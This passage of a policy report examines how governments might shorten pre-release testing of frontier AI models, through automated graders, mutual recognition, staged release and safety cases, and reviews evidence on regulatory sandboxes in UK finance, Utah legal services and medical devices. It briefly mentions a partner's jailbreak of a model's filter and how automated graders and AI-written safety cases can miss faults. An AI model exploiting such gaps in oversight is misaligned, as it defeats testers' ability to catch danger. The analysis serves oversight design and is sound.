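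An imperfect AI grader can still save most of the reading if people review only the records it flags. Suppose 10 of 1,000 test runs contain something dangerous, and the grader catches eight of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. People would then read about 58 records instead of 1,000 and miss two dangerous ones. That works well for a test meant to show that a danger is common. It may not be good enough for a conduct test that looks for one or two terrible actions, where testers should also read a random sample of the records that passed.

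NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first best-practice guide from the international network of institutes behind the joint exercise, recommends checking automated graders against human judgement. It also warns that testers who automate may end up measuring whatever a machine can score easily. The guide covers only automated tests that already exist, and leaves out red-teaming, tests of agents, conduct tests and studies of how much a model helps a person. These make up much of a frontier review and include the tests that take longest, on which the members are still furthest from agreement.

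### One institute's results in another country

Governments could save work by accepting each other's test results. Suppose Britain and the United States each had two test teams, and each country ran its own 30-day test on the same 24 models a year. Both would fall years behind. If each tested 12 and accepted the other's results, the mean wait would be under ten days. If all four teams shared one queue, it would be 2.5 days. More countries could join, since *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts 11 jurisdictions with testing institutes or similar bodies.

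The network was formed in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It has published three joint testing exercises and, in July 2026, the guide. These are agreements about method, and the network has not announced any agreement that would commit a member to accept another's verdict on a model. *Looking ahead* (2025) proposed that the EU AI Office and AISI move in that direction by aligning how they set and measure risk thresholds, so that each could recognise the other's measurements.

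The joint exercise suggests it is technically possible for institutes to recognise each other's test results. Changing an agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference to the hacking results. The choice of task set mattered far more, so institutes should agree on that first. Results on fraud and private data would be harder to recognise, because even trained graders disagreed about what counted as harm.

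Few members could offer results for others to recognise. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, traced each institute's role in the three exercises and found that the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, progressed from labelling data to designing tasks, but the records don't show it running a model. For most countries, recognition would therefore mean trusting Britain, Singapore or the United States. A mistaken result would also spread to every country that relied on it. Duplicate tests are partly a waste, but officials learned something because OpenAI and AISI both assessed Astra and reached different conclusions.

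The US government is the main political obstacle. It didn't take part in the third exercise, its threshold rests on a classified benchmark that foreign institutes can't check, and its centre no longer publishes its assessments. In February 2026 NIST (2026) said the centre would keep promoting American interests in the network. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the autumn dispute over AISI's access ended when the administration told developers they could share unreleased models with Britain. Developers can again have a model tested in both countries, but the change doesn't let one test serve both.

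### Testing while access widens

A staged release lets testers keep working while the first customers use the model and find problems the testers didn't think of. If Anthropic had first given Fable 5 to a few hundred partners, including Amazon, it might have fixed the filter to block Amazon's jailbreak before the public launch. Officials could also have delayed the next stage, which would have been easier than taking a product away from everyone.

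Trump's order doesn't use this overlap, because the government's review ends before the trusted partners get the model. To prepare for what the partners find, the order directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the scanning, checking and repair of software flaws, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access*. Officials could shorten the developer's wait by testing for the worst dangers in the first ten days and doing the rest of the tests during the partner stage.

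Vetted partners are a poor sample of the people who might misuse a model. They seldom try to run a scam or make a poison, and a few hundred firms won't find a fault that appears once in ten million conversations. Little has been published about what partners found during the staged releases of 2026. To make staged release reliable, developers and officials would have to agree beforehand what evidence allows the next stage to begin, because otherwise access widens on schedule whatever the partners report.

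### Safety cases

A safety case is a developer's structured argument that its product is safe enough, with evidence for each step, which a reviewer then challenges. British regulators have required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An AI developer might argue that its model won't help anyone make a biological weapon because the model fails at the hardest steps, filters block the rest, and monitoring would catch a user who got past the filters. The reviewer looks for the weakest part of the argument and repeats the tests it depends on.

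This moves work from the tester to the developer, who knows the model better. It also helps rule out a danger, which tests alone can't do, because the developer can combine several imperfect safeguards in one argument and state how much each has to achieve.

A safety case can mislead if its writer starts from the conclusion that the system is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main hazards, partly because those who prepared it assumed that its long service record meant it was safe. The aircraft's makers had produced the document, and the people who should have challenged it accepted it.

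OpenAI introduced safety cases in the months after the Hugging Face break-in. An internal advisory group may examine decisions to let employees or customers use a model, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee those decisions. The company says its new requirements slow its releases, so safety cases are not yet a proven way to save time. However, few outsiders check OpenAI's safety cases, and a public reviewer might benefit more from them.

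### Effects on the queue

All but two of the remedies change arrivals, test length or the number of teams in the queue calculation.

| Remedy | Term it changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and update rules | Arrivals | Fewer models need a full test. Screening adds a short test for each |
| Pre-agreed change plans | Arrivals | Fewer updates return, but the first review takes longer |
| Checkpoint access | None | The same work, or more, takes place before the developer starts to wait |
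| Shared software, standing tests, AI graders | Test length | Less setting up and reading, but little help with building new tests |
| Recognition of foreign results | Arrivals at each institute, or the number of teams if institutes share a queue | Each model needs one test instead of several |
| Staged release | None | The test takes as long, but costs the developer less |
| Safety cases | Test length | Shorter if the case is good, longer if the reviewer has to take a bad one apart |

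Checkpoint access works best with testers who stay with one developer and know its systems, but models wait much longer if each team serves only its own developers instead of taking whichever model comes next. An agency that wants both checkpoint access and a short queue needs a few people based at each developer and a shared pool of testers for the heavy testing.

A lenient update rule undermines any test before release, because a developer could get a modest early version cleared and add the dangerous abilities later as an update. Secret thresholds make it harder for institutes to recognize each other's results, since an institute can't responsibly accept a result without knowing what the test was. If a developer's AI model writes the safety case and a similar model grades the evidence, both may overlook the same fault. Automating both steps therefore saves the most time, but it also removes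 human readers where they would be most useful.

Reviewers have the fewest options with models whose weights will be published. Developers cannot widen access to these models in stages, and a change plan has little effect once anyone can retrain the model. Reviewers can still test checkpoints, automate routine work and share results, but they have to finish before the developer publishes the weights.

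## Have regulatory sandboxes worked in finance and other sectors?

The AI sandboxes in Spain, Utah and Vietnam are too new to show much, but finance has a ten-year record. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first sandbox to applications in June 2016. By 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022, *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*). The most detailed research is still on the UK one.

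### How the first sandbox worked

To enter the FCA's sandbox, a firm had to provide or support a financial service in the UK, have a new idea that would benefit consumers, need the sandbox, and be ready to test. The FCA admitted two groups of firms a year, and each group tested for six months. Since August 2021 it has accepted applications all year round (McKee and Troullinou, 2022, *The Evolution of the FCA Sandbox*).

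Each firm got a case officer, who helped it design the trial and explained which rules applied. The FCA could also waive some of its own rules or promise in a letter not to take enforcement action. It most often used the restricted authorisation, a licence for a small trial with legally binding limits, for example on the number or type of customers.

Other safeguards depended on the product. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee a full refund if the money got lost. One company promised homeowners that it would sell their house within 90 days or lend them 95% of its value without interest, and the FCA made it hold extra capital to cover those loans. In a trial of automated financial advice, customers received the computer's report immediately, but the firm told them not to act on it until a qualified adviser had checked it and a second message confirmed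 that it was suitable. Every firm also needed an exit plan for closing its trial at any point, and one used its plan because too few customers signed up.

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) covers the sandbox's first year. The FCA accepted 50 of 146 applicants across the first two groups, and 41 had tested or were still testing. (Its later figures give 55 acceptances for the same groups.) Some firms couldn't start as planned because banks refused to open accounts for them, which a sandbox can't fix. Three-quarters of the first group completed their trials, and about 90% of those moved towards a wider launch.

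Around a third of the firms that tested in the first group significantly changed their business models before launching. This is better evidence than the completion rate that the trials were useful, since a firm could complete a trial without learning anything.

### Faster authorisation

In *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), the FCA reported that it processed applications from insurance intermediaries and payments firms in the sandbox in about 60% of the usual time. An FCA speech, *Deeds not words*, put the saving at three months.

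The evaluation is more cautious than the speech. The samples were small, and the time was measured from when a firm submitted its application, which left out weeks of help beforehand. Part of the saving therefore comes from doing work earlier, as also happens when testers examine an AI model's checkpoints. But sandbox firms tended to have more complicated business models than ordinary applicants, so the FCA may have helped them more than the comparison suggests.

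A similar support scheme for asset managers cut the average time from 199 days to 102. The FCA attributed this to the substantial resources it and the firms had put in. American drug reviews sped up for much the same reason, after fees paid for more reviewers.

The evaluation also found that 76% of the firms tested in the first group were still active in the UK about two years later, compared with 57% of the applicants the FCA turned down. With 24 firms accepted and 45 rejected, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in six if admission made no difference. The FCA acknowledged that it couldn't know how each firm would have done without its help.

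### Help or selection?

The FCA's comparison has a second problem, selection. Suppose investors back 30% of inventive, well-prepared firms and 10% of the rest. If the FCA admits only firms of the first kind, sandbox firms will raise money three times as often as the others, even if the sandbox doesn't help them. To measure the sandbox's effect, researchers need a comparison group that was just as promising at the start.

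Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, built two such comparison groups. They searched PitchBook, a database of investment deals, for the 118 firms that the FCA had admitted by April 2019, and had 56 left after removing large companies and incomplete records. First they compared firms that had already entered the sandbox with firms that would enter later. Since the FCA eventually chose all of them, its preference for better firms should affect both groups equally. Then they matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 firms outside the sandbox that were similar in age, industry and location and had chief executives of the same sex.

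In both comparisons, firms raised about 15% more capital after entry. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by about half, or 3 percentage points from an average of 6.1%. The effect was largest in the third quarter after entry and had faded after about two years. Early and late entrants had similar funding trends before entry, which suggests that the FCA wasn't simply admitting firms whose funding was already growing.

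The researchers got the $700,000 figure by applying the 15% to the average deal. It is less reliable than the rise in probability. A typical firm raises nothing in most quarters, so they used the logarithm of one plus the amount raised, and percentages calculated this way depend partly on whether the amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars.

Small and young firms gained the most from entering the sandbox, and more of their money came from foreign and first-time investors, who know least about British start-ups. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less. Admission therefore seems to reassure investors, and the case officer does some of a lawyer's work. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), also found that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and filed many more patents than comparable firms.

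The timing of entry could still bias the results. A firm applies when its product is ready for customers, which is also when it looks for investors. Comparing it with a firm that enters a year later doesn't remove this bias, because the later firm's product isn't ready yet.

Hellmann and colleagues reached a less favourable result. They matched each sandbox start-up with another fast-growing start-up, chosen at random from the same industry and founding year, giving 38 pairs for fundraising and 46 for company size. Sandbox firms raised money in 17.4% of quarters, compared with 12.8% for their counterparts, and had about 22 employees on average, compared with 11. But sandbox firms raised money no more often after entry than before. They did so in 19.6% of quarters before entry and 16.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that the FCA selected firms that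 were already stronger and that the sandbox didn't improve their performance.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hellmann and colleagues' sample of a few dozen firms is too small to distinguish a modest benefit from none. Their data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 8 percentage points after entry to a rise of about 6, a range that includes the 3-point rise Cornelli and colleagues found. The studies also use different statistical models, which Hellmann's team thinks may explain part of the gap.

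Hellmann's team thinks the wider industry benefited most from the sandbox. Two to three quarters after a firm entered, more fast-growing start-ups appeared in its industry, and after a year more of the firms outside the sandbox raised money. Competitors may have copied solutions that the FCA had accepted. The first regulated equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, so later platforms knew they could probably do the same.

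The evidence for this is thin. The study covered each quarter from a year before entry to a year after, and found a significant rise after entry in only two quarters for new start-ups and one for fundraising. The FCA may also have admitted firms from industries that were about to grow anyway.

The FCA could test whether its sandbox works by admitting firms by lottery in a year when more of them meet its conditions than it can supervise. It would then track both the winners and the losers. Every firm it admitted would still meet the conditions, and after a few years it could compare two groups that differed only by chance.

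### Customers, rules and rivals

None of these studies measures harm to customers. Cornelli and colleagues thought it too early to study effects on consumers or financial stability, and the FCA said in 2019 that it couldn't quantify the effect on competition. According to the FCA's 2017 review, firms followed the standard safeguards in every trial, but a firm can do that and still sell a bad product.

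Some individual trials did measure benefits. HSBC and the start-up Pariti tested an app with automatic savings rules, and its users saved about 20% more than similar customers outside the trial. This is good evidence that the app helped people save, but it doesn't show whether HSBC needed a sandbox to test it.

The other main promise of a sandbox is better rules, and that benefit is equally hard to measure. The FCA has turned some of its informal answers to firms into general guidance, and it opened a group for stablecoins (digital currencies tied to the value of ordinary money) before new cryptoasset rules took effect. None of these studies traced how many rules changed because of a trial, or whether the changed rules worked better.

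Sandboxes may also hurt the firms outside them. *The Sandbox Paradox* (2020) warns that privileges for selected firms can distort the market and encourage cronyism. If investors treat admission as an endorsement, some of the extra 15% may be money that a rejected competitor would otherwise have received. Cornelli and colleagues reply that the sums are tiny compared with total British venture capital, which was about £3.8 billion in 2016. That rules out a general shortage of money, but two firms with nearly the same product could still be competing for the same investor.

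Surveys of many countries help governments plan their budgets, but they can't fill these gaps because they rely heavily on officials' accounts of their own schemes and have no comparison groups. In a 2019 survey by the World Bank and the Consultative Group to Assist the Poor (CGAP), a partnership housed at the Bank, regulators reported that running a sandbox cost them anywhere from about $25,000 to more than $1 million. A World Bank review in 2020 described how dozens of schemes choose firms and supervise them.

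### Lawyers in Utah

Utah has a better measure of harm in its sandbox for legal services, which is separate from the state's AI office. In most of the United States, only lawyers may own a law firm or give legal advice. In August 2020, Utah's Supreme Court began letting other companies do both with its permission, including through software. Participants regularly report the services they deliver and the complaints they receive. The court's regulators look for three kinds of harm: a wrong legal result, a right the customer failed to use, and a service the customer didn't need.

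Officials can track the number of complaints per service over time. In the early years, participants in Utah's sandbox delivered tens of thousands of services and drew roughly one harm-related complaint for every few thousand. That rate is reassuring but hard to interpret, because Utah has no matching figure for ordinary law firms. Complaints also miss some errors, since a tenant who loses a case she could have won may never find out that her advice was bad. Independent lawyers would catch more of these errors by reading a random sample of finished cases.

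The finance studies count money raised because investors' records are easy to obtain, while Utah had to require its data from the start. Officials running an AI sandbox could follow Utah's example by agreeing with each firm, before the trial, on what qualifies as harm and how to count it.

Temporary schemes can also last longer than planned. Utah's court first planned a two-year trial, then extended it to seven years. It later tightened admission, after which the number of participants fell. Neighbouring Arizona abolished its ban on outside ownership in 2021 without a trial and began permanently licensing firms with outside owners.

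### Medical devices in an airlock

The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, opened the AI Airlock in 2024 for medical devices that use AI. The programme accepted a handful of products in the first round and seven in the second. Each company works with the regulator and other specialists on a specific problem, such as how to detect when a program that summarises radiology findings has invented one. Some of this work is simulated, so the results don't affect patients.

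The Airlock doesn't relax the law, and companies that take part still need the usual approval. It mainly produces knowledge about how to test such devices. That makes it closer to a testing institute than the FCA's sandbox is, and its lessons could help companies that never applied. Because it has so few devices and no comparison group, we can't tell from it whether patients got safer products or got them sooner.

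### The Financial Conduct Authority's AI schemes

The FCA's ordinary sandbox already handles AI products. In 2025, 31% of applications to the sandbox and the FCA's advice service involved AI, according to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*. In the sandbox, Bourn AI tested software that uses generative AI to help assess small businesses for credit, and Count Finance tested an app that gives automated investment advice.

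The FCA has added two schemes for AI. The first, called the Supercharged Sandbox, offers data sets, AI software and computing power from the chipmaker NVIDIA. It is mainly for early experiments, and a firm that wants to try its product on real customers can apply to the ordinary sandbox afterwards. The Supercharged Sandbox's first group had 23 firms, chosen from 132 applicants.

Duncan (2026) reports in *FCA reveals details of second Supercharged Sandbox group with support from Anthropic* that the FCA received 199 applications for the second group, 51% more than for the first. The firms are working on payments and shopping by AI agents, access to finance, and fraud detection. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supports the scheme, but the tests cover the firms' products, not Anthropic's models. Its involvement also gives it a commercial advantage, since start-ups may keep using the model they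 began with.

The second scheme, AI Live Testing, began in autumn 2025 and lets firms try AI on real customers with the FCA's guidance. NatWest, Monzo and Santander were among the first participants. Large banks already have licences, lawyers and customers, so they need the scheme mostly to find out how the FCA will interpret its rules. Neither scheme has run long enough for a study to track firms' results over two years, as the funding research did.

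### How many firms a sandbox can take

The FCA (2026) released its figures for the ordinary sandbox after a freedom-of-information request:

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five groups, 2016 to 2019 | 375 | 131 | 35% |
| Sixth and seventh groups, 2020 and 2021 | 126 | 35 | 28% |
| After the seventh group, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
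| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The recent figures may rise a little, because some applicants were still waiting for a decision. By Little's law, 14 firms a year with six-month trials means about seven firms testing at any time. The FCA has handled more than that, with 63 trials under way or in preparation in April 2019. Even so, the world's best-known sandbox has handled a few dozen firms at once, in a country with thousands of financial firms.

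Applications to the FCA's sandbox nearly tripled in the latest year, but the number of places didn't grow, and lack of staff is only part of the reason. *Theme 4*, a page of FCA performance data, gives the most common reasons for refusal as no need for support (59%) and too little innovation (58%). The FCA also prefers firms that can apply for authorisation within three months. Turning firms away keeps the sandbox small and prevents a long queue.

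A small voluntary sandbox isn't a bottleneck, because a rejected firm can still apply for a licence through the ordinary process. But the FCA notes that for some unusual businesses, a restricted authorisation may be the only practical route. If the law made the sandbox compulsory, admitting one year's 142 applicants at 14 places a year would take about ten years.

More staff would help, but regulators can also supervise several firms with the same legal question together, as the FCA did with stablecoins. Publishing the answers costs almost nothing extra and lets other firms learn from the trial without needing their own place in the sandbox.

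### What carries over to frontier models

Even in finance, a small trial isn't always possible. Start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance themselves or run a trading venue mostly couldn't meet the entry requirements, because these businesses need substantial capital and tested systems from the first day. The FCA suggested that the insurance start-ups sell policies underwritten by an established insurer instead.

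Frontier models have a worse version of the insurers' problem. An insurer that sells only a few policies can still face a huge claim, but it can hold capital to pay it. If one user started an epidemic with a model's help, no amount of capital could compensate for the harm.

Frontier developers would also gain little of the benefit that the finance studies measured. Sandbox admission helped small, unknown firms whose managers had little legal experience. OpenAI and Google have legal departments and don't need a regulator's endorsement to attract investors.

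Products built on AI models are a better fit for sandboxes than the models themselves. A bank that wants an AI agent to move customers' money could start with a few hundred customers, small transfers and a refund guarantee. The FCA's two-message rule for automated advice would suit the agent, which would propose a payment immediately but move the money only after a person or a separate check had confirmed it.

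The test plan for such a trial would have to fix the model version throughout, or have the firm repeat its main checks after each change. The FCA's early trials seldom needed this condition. Developers replace their AI models so often that a product could change models midway through a six-month trial, and results from the first half might not apply to the second.

Frontier developers could adopt the exit plan without entering a sandbox. OpenAI's two-hour delay in stopping a training run in September is a good reason to do so. The FCA required even a bicycle insurance start-up to be ready to stop its trial at any moment, and a frontier developer could rehearse shutting down a model before any employee uses it.
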